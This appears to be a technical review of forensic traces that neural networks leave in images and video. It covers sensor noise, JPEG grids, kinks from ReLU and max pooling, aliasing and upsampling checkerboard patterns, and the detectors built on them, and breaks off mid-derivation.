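# Forensic traces of neural networks in images: detecting generated and altered pictures from the marks of network layers

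## Processing traces in photographs and generated images

Image forensics is the study of a digital picture's history through its pixels. Investigators, courts and newsrooms use it to find out which camera took a photograph, whether someone altered it and, in recent years, whether a camera took it at all. The last question arose because generators, which are neural networks that produce images, can now make pictures that pass for photographs to the naked eye. A generator computes an image in many arithmetic steps, and some of these steps leave a trace, which is a measurable pattern in the finished image (also called an "artefact"). Whether a trace can serve as evidence depends on how it arises and what else could have produced it.

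Analysts were studying processing traces in photographs before image generators existed. Before saving a photograph, a camera removes noise, fills in missing colours, adjusts white balance and brightness, and compresses the image. *ZERO* (Nikoukhah, Anger and colleagues, 2021) points out that these operations leave marks that are invisible to the eye but can be detected statistically. An analyst can use these marks to partly reconstruct which operations were applied, in what order and with what settings.

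Processing leaves traces in a photograph because the camera calculates many of its colour values from neighbouring pixels. Most sensors record only one of red, green and blue at each pixel, and the camera estimates the other two from the pixels nearby (demosaicing). Two of every three colour values therefore depend on their neighbours, and noise that was independent from pixel to pixel at the sensor no longer is. *Non-Semantic Evaluation of Image Forensics Tools* (Bammey, Nikoukhah and colleagues, 2021) describes how each processing step changes the noise. At the sensor, its variance increases linearly with brightness, σ² = A + Bu, where u is the noiseless intensity and A and B are constants. After demosaicing, each colour channel has its own curve of noise against brightness. White balance multiplies each channel by a different constant, gamma correction (the brightness adjustment) changes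 the curves so that they no longer rise steadily, and compression then lowers them.

### Sensor noise and the JPEG grid

Photo-response non-uniformity, or PRNU, comes from a flaw in a physical object. Small manufacturing differences make some pixels of a sensor slightly more responsive to light than others, and the pattern stays the same in every photo the camera takes. *High-level numerical simulations of noise in CCD and CMOS photosensors* (2014) puts the usual size of the effect at 1 to 2 per cent of the signal. Martin, Maxion and Newman (2024), in *Forensic Camera Identification*, write a photo as

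I = I₀ + I₀K + Θ

where I₀ is the picture a perfect sensor would have recorded, K is the PRNU pattern and Θ is all the other noise. Nobody can observe I₀, so the analyst approximates it with a denoising filter F and subtracts: W = I − F(I). What remains is the noise residual, with K somewhere inside it. One residual is too noisy to characterise a camera. The standard procedure therefore combines 30 of them,

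K̂ = Σ WI / Σ I²

which gives brighter pixels more weight because the pattern scales with light. It then removes whatever JPEG compression or the camera model would explain, and scores how sharply the residual of the questioned photo matches the result. A score above 60 counts as a match.

The figure of 60 comes from the study that made the method standard for court use, which tested 1,053,580 Flickr photographs from about 6,900 cameras. The method recognised 97.62 per cent of true matches and produced a false match about once in 42,000 comparisons. These results are excellent, but they come from Flickr, where people upload their best pictures. When Martin and colleagues ran the same algorithm on a new set of smartphone images, under-exposed photos gave a false match about once in 200 comparisons, and the method missed 17 per cent of true matches in over-exposed photos. An expert examining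 a dark phone photo therefore cannot simply quote the Flickr figure. Martin and colleagues also cite a later Flickr study in which pictures from other cameras of the same model, the Fujifilm X-T30, almost always matched the wrong camera. *A leak in PRNU based source identification* (2020) concludes that the method's effectiveness on the most recent devices needs to be re-examined.

The JPEG grid comes from the compression algorithm, not from a flaw. JPEG splits a picture into blocks of 8×8 pixels and processes each one separately. The discrete cosine transform converts a block's 64 pixel values into 64 wave amplitudes, from coarse to fine. JPEG then divides each amplitude by a number from a table and rounds the result. In one block that Nikoukhah and colleagues use as an example, the coarsest amplitude, 102, is divided by 16 and rounded to 6, while the finest, −3, is divided by 99 and rounded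 to 0. Many of the fine amplitudes become zero.

Cutting the decompressed picture along the original block lines gives those zeros again, or values very close to zero. Cutting it along other lines gives fewer of them because the blocks straddle the original boundaries. The grid can start in 64 positions, so the method of Nikoukhah and colleagues tries them all. For each pixel, it counts the near-zero amplitudes in each of the 64 blocks that contain that pixel and records the grid position of the block with the highest count. These positions largely agree in a JPEG but scatter in an uncompressed picture. A binomial test, corrected for the very large number of windows and positions tested, determines whether they agree more than they would by chance.

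The same test works on part of a picture. If one region has a misaligned or missing grid and the rest of the picture has a normal one, that is a sign of editing. Someone who pastes in a piece of another JPEG without regard to the grid has a 63 in 64 chance of misaligning the two grids, according to Bammey and colleagues. Inpainting software fills a chosen region with generated pixels, which have no JPEG history, as *Dual JPEG Compatibility* (2024) notes.

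Real photographs contain sensor noise, while generated images have a different kind of residual because a generator has no sensor. *Effective Synthetic Image Detection via Noise Residual Clustering* (2026) uses this difference. Like JPEG compression, however, a generator uses arithmetic that repeats at fixed spacings.

### The parts of a generator

A neural network passes grids of numbers through a series of layers, and training sets the numerical weights that each layer uses. Much of the computation in an image network is convolution. A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, called the kernel, over the input. At each position, it multiplies the same weights by the numbers beneath them and adds the products to get one output number. Dumoulin and Visin (2016), in *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning*, give the side length of the output as ⌊(i − k)/s⌋ + 1 for an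 input of side i, a kernel of side k and a stride (step size) of s. For example, a 3×3 kernel with a stride of 2 produces a 2×2 output from a 5×5 input.

An activation function, a simple rule applied to each number separately, usually follows the convolution. ReLU, for example, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Convolution is linear, and a stack of linear steps is equivalent to a single linear step, so extra layers would add nothing without activation functions. Pooling shrinks a grid by replacing each small window with one number. If a window holds 3, 7, 1 and 4, max pooling gives 7 and average pooling gives 3.75.

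Upsampling turns a small grid into a larger one. A common method is the transposed convolution, which *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) explains simply. The layer multiplies the whole kernel by each input number, places the resulting patches on a larger grid, each at its own offset, and adds them where they overlap. With patches one pixel apart, a 2×2 input and a 2×2 kernel give a 3×3 output. If the patches are two pixels apart instead, every second output pixel is computed with the same kernel weights, and a pattern with that spacing can remain in the finished picture. A decoder is a chain of convolutions, activations and upsampling steps that outputs pixels.

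The main families of generator arrange these parts differently. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), the generator is trained against a second network that tries to tell its output from real images. In the classic convolutional design described in *A review of Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs) and its applications* (2021), the generator starts from a short list of random numbers, enlarges it through successive layers of transposed convolution and applies ReLU everywhere except at the output. It uses no pooling, so it cannot leave a trace of max pooling.

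An autoencoder consists of an encoder, which compresses an image x into a smaller code z, and a decoder, which rebuilds an approximation of x from z. Shirvani (2026) explains in *Image Generation Models* that training reduces the squared difference between the original and the copy, which pulls the output towards an average and can blur it. A variational autoencoder (VAE) adds a penalty that keeps the codes close to a standard bell-shaped distribution, so that a random code also decodes to a plausible image.

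Latent diffusion puts a second network between the encoder and the decoder. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) introduced it to save computation. The encoder shrinks each side of the image by a factor f; with f = 8, a 512×512 picture becomes a 64×64 grid. The second network is trained to remove noise from such grids. To generate a picture, it starts with pure noise and removes it step by step, and the decoder then turns the clean grid into pixels in a single pass. The picture is composed in the small grid, but the decoder computes the final value of every pixel.

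That may not hold for much longer. Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Without a Decoder*, still call latent diffusion the dominant method for generating images and video, but their own system replaces the convolutional decoder with a single linear layer at the end of the denoising network, which outputs the pixels, typically in 16×16 patches. Yan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Pixel-Space Diffusion Transformers*, survey models that denoise pixels directly and have no autoencoder. As these designs spread, the absence of a convolutional decoder's trace will be weaker evidence that an image was not generated.

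### Making a weak trace visible

The scene hides these patterns in any single picture. To isolate them, Marra, Gragnaniello and colleagues (2018), in *Do GANs leave artificial fingerprints?*, applied the PRNU procedure to GANs. They denoised each generated image, subtracted the result from the original and modeled the residual as R = F + W, where F is a fixed pattern and W is noise that differs from image to image. Averaging N residuals preserves F and reduces independent noise by a factor of √N, about 23 for the 512 images they used. An average of two residuals was mostly noise, but with 512 the averages for both GANs tested had settled into stable, nearly periodic patterns. The residual of a new image correlated with the pattern of its own GAN and hardly at all with the other's.

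Such patterns are easier to see in a spectrum, which shows the strength of each spatial frequency in an image. The Fourier transform computes it by rewriting the image as a sum of waves. Slow waves make up the broad shapes and fast waves the fine texture, while a pattern that repeats every eight pixels concentrates its energy in a few isolated peaks. *On the detection of synthetic images generated by diffusion models* (Corvi, Cozzolino and colleagues, 2022) averaged 1,000 residuals and then transformed the average. A follow-up, *Intriguing properties of synthetic images* (Corvi, Cozzolino and colleagues, 2023), transformed each residual first and then averaged the squared magnitudes. Averaging first removes noise well because it cancels whatever moves between images, but it would also cancel a generator's pattern if its position shifted. Averaging squared magnitudes keeps a shifting pattern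 but leaves a background of noise.

A plain high-pass filter, which keeps only the high frequencies, can replace the denoiser. Mandelli, Vila-Portela and colleagues (2025) built a detector on such a filter in *Beyond Spectral Peaks*. The method also works on video. *Seeing What Matters* (2025) reports that spectra averaged over the frames of 150 videos show peaks for synthetic sources and none for real footage.

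Averaging over many images can show a generator's pattern, but an analyst usually has only one disputed picture and must find the pattern in a single noisy residual. The difficulty varies by generator. In 2022, Corvi and colleagues saw strong peaks from Stable Diffusion and much weaker ones from DALL·E 2. An analyst can also mistake the cause of a clear pattern. In 2023, Corvi and colleagues found a regular grid in the output of two diffusion models and traced it to the training pictures of bedrooms, all JPEG files at quality 75, whose compression grid the models had reproduced.

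### Four questions about one image

An examiner may want to know whether a neural network processed an image, whether a network generated its content, which region someone altered, and which model was responsible. *Chroma Clues* (2026) treats detection, localisation and attribution (naming the generator) as the core tasks of the field, and *Methods and Trends in Detecting Generated Images* (Mahara and Rishe, 2025) describes a 2020 system that attempts all three from the same pixel statistics. These tasks leave out whether a network processed the image, which is the only one of the four questions that an examiner can answer directly from a network trace.

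Mandelli and colleagues ran real photographs through the encoder and decoder of latent diffusion models such as Stable Diffusion 3.5, with no diffusion step in between. The content stays almost the same, but the average spectrum acquires peaks like those of generated images, though fainter. Researchers call such pictures "laundered". A decoder trace in a laundered picture correctly indicates that a decoder processed it, even though the scene is real.

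Cameras can make it even harder to distinguish processed photographs from generated images. *Addressing Image Authenticity When Cameras Use Generative AI* (2026) describes phones whose built-in processor may use generative models for digital zoom. A licence plate too distant for the lens to resolve can look sharp because the network supplied the detail. The picture is then partly generated, even though the owner has not edited it. Calling an image "generated" rather than "processed" therefore requires evidence of what the network did to the content, and the answer may be a matter of degree.

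To locate an edit, the analyst has to find an area that has the trace and another that lacks it, then rule out causes other than editing. For example, the grid test of Nikoukhah and colleagues often gives no usable reading in saturated areas. To attribute an image to a model, the analyst needs reference patterns from the candidate models, some reason to think the true source is among them, and a trace distinctive enough to count as a model fingerprint. Generators with a common architecture can leave similar patterns, as Corvi and colleagues saw with Taming Transformers and DALL·E Mini.

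### Error rates and thresholds

A detector gives each image a score, and its user picks a threshold above which an image counts as fake. For example, if four fakes score 0.35, 0.55, 0.70 and 0.90, and five authentic photographs score 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40 and 0.60, a threshold of 0.5 flags three of the four fakes (a true-positive rate of 75 per cent) and one of the five photographs (a false-positive rate of 20 per cent). Raising the threshold to 0.65 lowers the false-positive rate to zero and the true-positive rate to 50 per cent. The AUC, or "area under the curve", does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a random fake scores higher than a random authentic image, which would be 0.5 by chance. In this example the fake scores higher in 17 of the 20 possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.85.

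A detector can have a high AUC and still be useless in practice. If compression halved every score in the example, the order would stay the same and so would the AUC, but at a threshold of 0.5 the detector would flag nothing. Corvi and colleagues found a similar problem in 2022. Their best detector, trained on fakes from only one GAN, reached an AUC of 0.929 on Stable Diffusion images but an accuracy of 62.1 per cent at its fixed threshold. In a further test, they combined two versions of the detector and recalibrated the scores with two real and two synthetic images for each generator. Average accuracy rose from 64.5 to 87.8 per cent, while the AUC stayed at 0.941. This recalibration requires images from the suspect generator, because the best threshold differs from one generator to another, as *Synthetic Image Detection with CLIP* (2026) notes.

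Mandelli and colleagues avoided that requirement by setting the threshold of their simple filter-based detector on real photographs alone, so that it flagged 5 per cent of them. The version that looks for an eight-pixel pattern then caught 98.5 per cent of DALL·E 3 images and 53.6 per cent of those from Stable Diffusion XL. This method does need authentic images that resemble the one in dispute. If they differ, the false-positive rate can change quickly, as it did with the under-exposed phone photos in the PRNU tests. Boato, Montibeller and colleagues (2025) write in *Don't Guess, Escalate* that forensic practitioners rarely calibrate confidence scores, so a score of 0.9 need not mean a 90 per cent chance that the image is fake.

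## Abrupt slope changes from ReLU and max pooling

ReLU and max pooling can put a kink, or abrupt change of slope, into a smooth signal, which convolution cannot do because it only scales and adds. ReLU's output is flat while its input is below zero and climbs once the input rises above zero. Max pooling outputs the largest number in a window, so a kink can appear when one number overtakes another as the largest. In both cases the slope jumps but the output does not. Liu, Wong and Dai (2021), in *Modeling the Nonsmoothness of Modern Neural Networks*, named this property nonsmoothness and proposed the kinks as a forensic trace for detecting deepfakes, videos in which a network has replaced or altered someone's face. They reasoned that if the network adds kinks to footage that had none, a classifier could look for them.

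### Measuring a kink

Take the brightness of one pixel as a function f(t) of time. Liu and colleagues call f smooth if its derivative exists at every t, and nonsmooth at t₀ if the slope just before t₀ differs from the slope just after it, f′(t₀⁻) ≠ f′(t₀⁺). A video gives f only at separate frames, a time Δ apart, so they replace the derivative with a second difference and flag a kink wherever

|f(t + Δ) + f(t − Δ) − 2f(t)| > τ

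for some threshold τ. On a straight line the left side is zero, however steep the line, because the middle value is the average of its two neighbours.

At −0.1, 0 and 0.1, ReLU has the values 0, 0 and 0.1, so its second difference is 0.1. Softplus, ln(1 + eˣ), is a smooth version of ReLU. Its values at the same points are 0.64440, 0.69315 and 0.74440, so its second difference is about 0.0025. A threshold of 0.02, which Liu and colleagues use as an illustration, flags only ReLU.

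For max pooling, their example is a window that holds 0, 0, 2 − t and t. The largest entry is 2 − t until t = 1, so the output falls, and t after that, so the output rises. At t = 0.9, 1 and 1.1 the output is 1.1, 1 and 1.1, so the second difference is 0.2. This is twice the figure for ReLU because the slope changes from −1 to 1 instead of from 0 to 1. Average pooling over the same window gives a constant ½ because one entry rises as fast as the other falls.

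### The autoencoder experiment

To test whether such kinks reach the output of a whole network, Liu and colleagues needed videos whose true signal was smooth. They rendered half an ellipsoid, a very rough stand-in for a face, under a point of light moving at constant speed. An autoencoder then rebuilt each video frame by frame, so they could compare every pixel before and after. They trained autoencoders of two designs, one with ReLU and max pooling and the other with softplus and average pooling, on 10,000 still renderings with the light in random positions.

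The brightness curve of a typical pixel looks smooth after either network, but its second differences are visibly larger after ReLU with max pooling. The team averaged the absolute second difference over all pixels and frames of each video, using 100 videos with random light paths and ten trained networks. Softplus with average pooling hardly changed this average, while ReLU with max pooling clearly raised it.

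A second experiment, in some ways cleaner, used videos made from handwritten sevens. Each video starts from one digit and adds a fixed pattern of random noise, whose strength grows by the same small amount in every frame. Each input pixel's value therefore changes linearly, with a second difference of exactly zero, so any nonzero second difference in the output must come from the network. Both designs produced some nonsmoothness, but ReLU with max pooling produced much more.

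These results support the mechanism, with two reservations. First, both experiments changed the activation and the pooling together, so how much each contributed is unknown. This matters for image generators because the classic convolutional GAN has ReLU but no pooling. Second, the ellipsoid videos are not perfectly smooth. The rendering formula sets brightness to max(v·n, 0), where v is the direction of the light and n is the direction the surface faces. This is itself a ReLU, so the brightness of a point near the rim has a kink when the point passes into shadow, even before a network processes the video. Few pixels of an ellipsoid are affected, but shadows and moving edges often cause such kinks in real scenes.

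### How kinks pass through the layers

Predicting how strong the kinks are when they reach the pixels would help a classifier, and Liu and colleagues worked this out layer by layer. The average second difference measures this strength poorly because even a smooth curve has small second differences when sampled at finite steps, and these add up over many frames. The team therefore kept only the peaks, meaning values more than ten times the mean and the median of the pixel's own series, and added up their sizes. They call the total the sum of the magnitude of peaks (SMP).

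Convolution has the simplest rule. If one signal has a kink at t₁ and another has a kink at t₂, their sum has both kinks, each with its original change of slope. Multiplying a signal by a weight w multiplies its kinks by |w|. So as long as no two kinks coincide,

SMP of output = Σ |w| × SMP of input,

where the sum runs over all the numbers beneath the kernel. Kinks that coincide can partly cancel, and the rule then gives too large a result. The team assumed that this does not happen, since kinks were rare in their data.

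Because an analyst seldom knows the weights of a suspect network, Liu and colleagues tested the rule with every weight replaced by a single average value, as well as with the actual weights. They used the second convolutional layer of the ellipsoid networks because the input to the first is smooth and has no peaks. The predictions fitted the measured sums with an R² of 0.842 for the average weight and 0.944 for the actual ones, where 1 would be a perfect linear fit. For the decoder's three transposed convolutions, which also cause checkerboard patterns, the values were 0.79, 0.65 and 0.87. A high R² shows that predictions and measurements rise and fall together, but they may still differ in size because the fitted line allows for any constant factor between them.

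ReLU can remove kinks as well as create them. If its input stays negative, the output is zero and any kink disappears. If the input stays positive, the kink passes unchanged, and if the input crosses zero, a new kink appears. The model for this step gives the probability density of the output sum y for an input sum x:

f(y | x) = (1 − θ) δ(y) + θ N(y; x, σ)

The output y is exactly zero with probability 1 − θ, as represented by δ(y). Otherwise, it follows a bell curve centred on x. The formula describes how kinks are removed or passed on well enough, but it describes their creation poorly. A smooth input has x = 0, so the formula predicts a y at or near zero, yet the team's data include units where ReLU turned a smooth input into a sizeable kink.

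The model for max pooling uses the largest SMP in the window. If that value is below 0.0025, the output follows a fixed bell curve. Above 0.0025, the output either stays close to the largest input or follows another fixed bell curve, to cover cases where pooling selects an entry without kinks. When the models for convolution, ReLU and max pooling were applied in sequence, the predicted distribution of sums closely matched the simulated one. Liu and colleagues left modelling the whole network for later work. Estimating θ, σ and the pooling constants also requires paired values from inside the network, which an analyst with only a suspect video does not have.

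### Frame rate, rounding and noise

Liu and colleagues define the trace by how values change over time, so it does not exist in a single photograph, which has only one value per pixel. Taking second differences across neighbouring pixels instead would not help much, because photographs are full of edges, where the slope changes abruptly even without a network.

In a video, the time between frames decides how far a kink stands out from ordinary motion. Just before a kink at t₀ the curve is close to a straight line with slope f′(t₀⁻), and just after it to a line with slope f′(t₀⁺). Put both lines into the second difference, and f(t₀) cancels, which leaves

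Δ × [f′(t₀⁺) − f′(t₀⁻)].

On a smooth stretch the two slopes are equal and this term vanishes. The largest term left is the curvature, Δ² × f″(t). Halving the time between frames therefore halves a kink but cuts smooth motion to a quarter. With a step of 0.1, the kink of ReLU was 40 times as large as the bend of softplus. With a step of 0.01 the figures are 0.01 and 0.000025, a ratio of 400. (If the kink falls between two frames, its size divides between them, in the worst case half and half.)

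But a high frame rate also makes the kinks smaller, while rounding errors stay the same size. Ordinary video stores brightness in whole grey levels from 0 to 255. Rounding shifts each value by up to half a level, and the second difference counts the middle value twice, so the errors can add up to ½ + ½ + 1 = 2 grey levels. The typical error is smaller, with a standard deviation of √(6/12), or about 0.7 levels, if the rounding errors are independent.

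The kinks in the experiments are about one grey level or smaller. In the ellipsoid pixel that Liu and colleagues plot, the largest second differences are about 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 1.5 grey levels. The averages over whole videos are below about 0.001, or a quarter of a level. In the videos of sevens, the peaks reach about half a level. Those videos could not be stored accurately as 8-bit files, because a typical input pixel changes by only 0.05 levels per frame.

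Rounding also creates kinks. Suppose brightness rises steadily from 100.0 to 101.2 in steps of 0.3. The file records 100, 100, 101, 101, 101, so the second differences are 1, −1 and 0, although the true signal is a straight line. A detector that looks for small slope changes would find them in any slow fade.

Sensor noise is a bigger problem. If each frame carries independent noise with standard deviation σ, the second difference has a standard deviation of √6 σ, or about 2.4σ. Noise with a standard deviation of one grey level is therefore enough to hide a kink of 1.5 levels. Video compression then alters the frames further.

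The inheritance rule for convolutions suggests a way around this. When a hidden unit crosses zero, every pixel that depends on it bends in the same frame, so an analyst could look for many weak bends at one moment instead of one strong bend in a single pixel. Liu and colleagues did not try this, and an analyst would have to distinguish these bends from the effects of flickering lamps and automatic exposure, which also change many pixels at once.

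### Second differences in real video

Liu and colleagues outlined a deepfake classifier but did not build it, so they report no false-positive rate, AUC or results on real footage. No later test of the SMP on real deepfakes appears to have been published. In *Individualized Deepfake Detection Exploiting Traces Due to Double Neural-Network Operations*, Rahman, Liu and colleagues (2023) worked with real face swaps of public figures but used a different trace. They pass a suspect face through a network that imitates the face-swapping tool. A face that has already been through such a network changes much less than an authentic one. Using this trace raised the AUC from 0.92 to 0.94.

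In *D3*, Zheng, Suo and colleagues (2025) apply second differences to real and generated video for a different reason. They start from mechanics and argue that generators get acceleration wrong. A pretrained vision network turns each frame into a list of features. Their method measures the distance between the features of successive frames, takes the differences between successive distances, and computes the standard deviation of those differences over up to two seconds of video. Real videos fluctuated more than generated ones, which is the reverse of what the kink hypothesis would predict. The AUC averaged 0.977 on the GenVideo collection.

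*Learning Reconstruction Errors as Spatiotemporal Evidence for AI-Generated Video Detection* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows second differences of the raw pixels. In its real examples, these are spread over both the moving subject and the background. In clips from the generators Sora and AnimateDiff-v2, they are concentrated on the moving subject. The real footage is not smooth, which fits poorly with the kink hypothesis's assumption that the authentic signal is the smooth one.

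Jiang and colleagues also retested D3. It still reached an average AUC of 0.974 on GenVideo, but only 0.697 on another collection, VideoPhy, and 0.647 on clips from recent generators such as Seedance. The drop may be partly due to the choice of authentic videos for comparison. Newer generators cannot fully explain it, since Zheng and colleagues had reported near-perfect detection on VideoPhy.

Second differences can still help detect clips from recent generators. In another test, Jiang and colleagues subtracted an autoencoder's copy of each frame from the frame itself and trained a classifier on the second differences of the remainder. It reached an AUC of 0.901 on the recent clips, and their full detector, which learns its own way of combining three successive frames, reached 0.944. But the detector samples only two frames per second. In half a second, ordinary motion bends a pixel's brightness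 far more than an activation function does, so this result is little evidence about kinks.

*Beyond Spatial Frequency* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a test on actual deepfakes. It computes a spectrum over time for every pixel of a face across 32 frames. Fakes showed a fine fluctuation, particularly around the eyes, that was missing in real videos, and this time the direction agrees with the kink hypothesis. The complete detector, which combines these spectra with ordinary video features, averaged an AUC of 0.922 on five datasets it had not trained on, but it lost much of its accuracy under heavy compression.

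The fluctuation seems to come from uneven blending of the pasted face from frame to frame, since Kim and colleagues describe skin tones with borders that appear and then vanish. Before computing the spectra, they subtract a median-filtered copy of each frame, which leaves mostly fine detail. In a simpler classifier that used only the temporal spectra, omitting this step cut the average score from 92.3 to 62.3. The raw brightness of a pixel over time, which the nonsmoothness detector uses, therefore held little usable evidence in this case.

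### Generators with smooth activations

Many image generators do not use ReLU. A common alternative is SiLU, also called swish, which multiplies x by 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). Its overall shape is similar to ReLU's, but it has no kink. With a step of 0.1, its second difference at zero is about 0.005, which is below the illustrative threshold of 0.02 and would not be flagged.

*Tracing Hyperparameter Dependencies for Model Parsing via Learnable Graph Pooling Network* (2023), a paper on inferring a generator's design from its images, lists the activation function of each model it covers. A latent diffusion model and several versions of an improved diffusion model use SiLU, a smooth function, in their last block. Among the GANs, InfoGAN uses leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative numbers instead of removing them and so still has a kink at zero. An image without kinks could therefore come from a generator with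 smooth activations as easily as from a camera, so the absence of kinks does not help show that an image is real.

### New frequencies within a single image

Activation functions also leave marks across a single picture, so no video is needed to find them. In *Alias-Free Generative Adversarial Networks*, the paper that introduced StyleGAN3, Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2021) analysed the effect in order to make better animations. In the previous model, StyleGAN2, fine detail such as fur and hair stuck to fixed pixel positions while the head beneath it moved. The researchers traced this to aliasing, which happens when samples are too far apart to capture a wave and a slower wave appears in its place.

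Their analysis treats the grid of numbers inside a network as samples of a continuous picture. A grid with s samples per unit of length can represent waves of up to s/2 cycles per unit. Only activation functions add new frequencies, since convolution just changes the strength of existing waves and ideal upsampling adds none. For instance, ReLU turns a sine wave of amplitude 1 into the sum of a constant, the same wave at half strength, and an endless series of waves at 2, 4, 6 and more times the original frequency, whose amplitudes start at about 0.21, 0.04 and 0.02.

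If a row of 16 samples holds a wave of 3 cycles, ReLU adds waves of 6, 12, 18 and more cycles, but the row can only represent waves of up to 8. The wave of 12 cycles has the same values at the 16 sample points as a wave of 16 − 12 = 4 cycles, so the later layers receive a wave of 4 cycles. If the original wave shifts slightly to the right, this 4-cycle wave moves three times as far to the left. Detail built on such waves therefore cannot follow the object it belongs to. Karras and colleagues found that the network amplifies even faint aliasing and combines it across layers into textures fixed to the pixel grid.

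A smooth activation function also creates new frequencies, but the effect is weaker. The endless series decays slowly because ReLU has a kink, whereas the high frequencies fall off much faster for a smooth function. Karras and colleagues name both ReLU and the smooth function swish as sources of aliasing. A generator can therefore have no kinks over time and still alias within each frame.

To reduce this aliasing, StyleGAN3 temporarily doubles the resolution of the grid, applies the activation function, filters out the frequencies that the normal grid cannot hold, and shrinks the result again. The test of this method shifts the generator's input and compares the new output with a shifted copy of the original, scoring their agreement in decibels. Adding the filtered activations to a partly rebuilt network raised the score from 24.62 to 30.60, which cuts the squared error to about a quarter.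 In the finished rotation-capable version of StyleGAN3, omitting the temporary doubling lowered the score from 66.65 to 39.96. However, the omission did not reduce the quality of still images (their error score improved slightly, from 4.50 to 4.38), and it shortened training by about a third. Developers of still-image generators therefore have little incentive to remove this kind of aliasing.

The decibel score has limited forensic use because measuring it requires access to the generator to shift its input. An analyst with one finished picture can only look for traces in the picture itself. Detail that stays at the same pixel positions from picture to picture is the kind of pattern that averaging many noise residuals brings out, but Karras and colleagues did not test this or build a detector. They reported that the spectra of StyleGAN3 images closely match those of the training photographs,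 more closely than those of several earlier designs do.

*Alias-Free Latent Diffusion Models* (2025) extends the filter beyond GANs by wrapping the activation functions of latent diffusion in the same doubling and shrinking, and notes that few researchers had studied aliasing in such models. Filtering the activations addresses only one of the two causes that Karras and colleagues identified. The other is upsampling, because practical filters are not ideal and leave a faint trace of the smaller grid in the larger one.

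## Periodic patterns from upsampling

Upsampling can leave a pattern with a fixed spacing because neighbouring output pixels depend on different parts of the same kernel. We can derive this pattern either by counting how many inputs reach each pixel or by tracking how upsampling changes the spectrum. Both methods lead to the same condition on the kernel's weights, which also shows when a network could avoid the pattern.

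### Uneven overlap

*Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts* (Odena, Dumoulin and Olah, 2016) traced the checkerboard textures of early generated pictures to transposed convolution. In a single row of pixels, with a kernel of width 3 and a stride of 2, the first input number contributes to output positions 0, 1 and 2, the second to positions 2, 3 and 4, and the third to positions 4, 5 and 6. Positions 2 and 4 therefore receive two contributions, while positions 1, 3 and 5 receive one. If every input and every weight is 1, the output is 1, 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 1, so a uniform input produces stripes. In two dimensions the horizontal and vertical counts multiply, so some pixels receive four contributions and others one.

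The overlap is uneven whenever the stride does not divide the kernel width. A kernel of width 4 with a stride of 2 gives every pixel two contributions, yet Odena and colleagues found that networks with this layout often produce a milder version of the pattern. The reason is that the weights matter as well as the count. With weights a, b, c and d, a uniform input of 1 gives a + c at even positions and b + d at odd ones, so the stripes vanish only if

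a + c = b + d.

Weights of 1, 2, 1 and 2 give alternating values of 2 and 4, which is as uneven as the example with width 3. Training can produce balanced weights, but only by excluding many useful kernels.

Changing the layers of a GAN confirmed that transposed convolution caused the patterns. The pictures had patterns with spacings of 2 and 4 pixels when the last two layers used transposed convolution. The 4-pixel pattern disappeared when only the last layer used it. No pattern was visible when every layer instead copied the nearest value and then applied an ordinary convolution. The same differences appeared before training, while the weights were still random, so the training pictures could not have caused them.

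Periodic patterns can also come from a GAN's discriminator, because the generator learns from corrections passed back through it. When the discriminator began with a stride-2 convolution, the corrections affected some pixels more than others, and a generator with no built-in tendency toward or against such patterns developed a strong 2-pixel pattern.

### Copies of the spectrum

*Detecting and Simulating Artifacts in GAN Fake Images (Extended Version)* (Zhang, Karaman and Chang, 2019) shows how transposed convolution affects frequencies. A transposed convolution with stride 2 is equivalent to inserting a zero after every number and then applying an ordinary convolution. For example, the Fourier transform of the row (3, 1) has two entries, the sum 3 + 1 = 4 and the difference 3 − 1 = 2. Inserting the zeros gives (3, 0, 1, 0), whose transform is (4, 2, 4, 2), two copies of the original spectrum.

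This holds for a row of any length N. The inserted zeros add nothing to the sum, so the new transform is

X′(k) = Σ x(n) exp(−2πi · k · 2n / 2N) = Σ x(n) exp(−2πi · kn / N).

Increasing k by N multiplies each term by exp(−2πi · n), which is 1. The entries from N to 2N − 1 therefore repeat the entries from 0 to N − 1.

The convolution that follows has to remove the copy. In the example, the third entry, 4, is a copy of the row's overall brightness. It sits at the highest frequency the row can hold, a wave that changes sign at every pixel, which is the stripe pattern from the previous derivation. A kernel with weights a, b, c and d multiplies this entry by a − b + c − d, which is zero exactly when a + c = b + d.

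Copying the nearest value fits the same scheme, with a fixed kernel of (1, 1) that turns (3, 0, 1, 0) into (3, 3, 1, 1). Since 1 − 1 = 0, the kernel completely removes the copy of the overall brightness, but it only weakens the copies of other slow waves, which lie at nearby frequencies. A stronger filter would remove more, but Zhang and colleagues point out that it could also blur the picture, which would be another way to detect it.

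Overall brightness is usually the largest entry in a picture's spectrum, so the copies that upsampling makes of it stand out as isolated peaks. Each further doubling stretches the existing patterns to twice their spacing and can add a new one that repeats every two pixels. Zhang and colleagues show a face from a generator that doubled the grid twice. Its spectrum has bright spots at a quarter and three quarters of the width and height. A latent diffusion decoder that turns a 64×64 grid into a 512×512 picture doubles it three times, so peaks can appear at every multiple of one eighth of the sampling frequency, which corresponds to a pattern that repeats every eight pixels in the picture.

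### Detectors built on the pattern

Zhang and colleagues trained a classifier on spectra instead of pixels and tested it on CycleGAN, a network that turns pictures of one category into another, such as horses into zebras. After training on horse pictures alone, the pixel version averaged 81.2 per cent accuracy over 14 categories and the spectrum version 92.9 per cent. After training on apples, the pixel version did better (63.7 per cent against 57.1), apparently because the apple photographs were heavily compressed and had little fine detail left. To train without fakes from the suspect generator, they also built AutoGAN, a simulator that passes real photographs through a network of the same general design, trained to reproduce its input. A classifier trained on the spectra of these copies reached 94.0 per cent accuracy without any CycleGAN pictures in its training.

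Durall, Keuper and Keuper (2020), in *Watch your Up-Convolution*, reduced the two-dimensional spectrum F to a single curve. For each frequency ω they added up the energy on a ring around the centre:

A(ω) = ∫ |F(ω cos φ, ω sin φ)|² dφ, with φ running from 0 to 2π.

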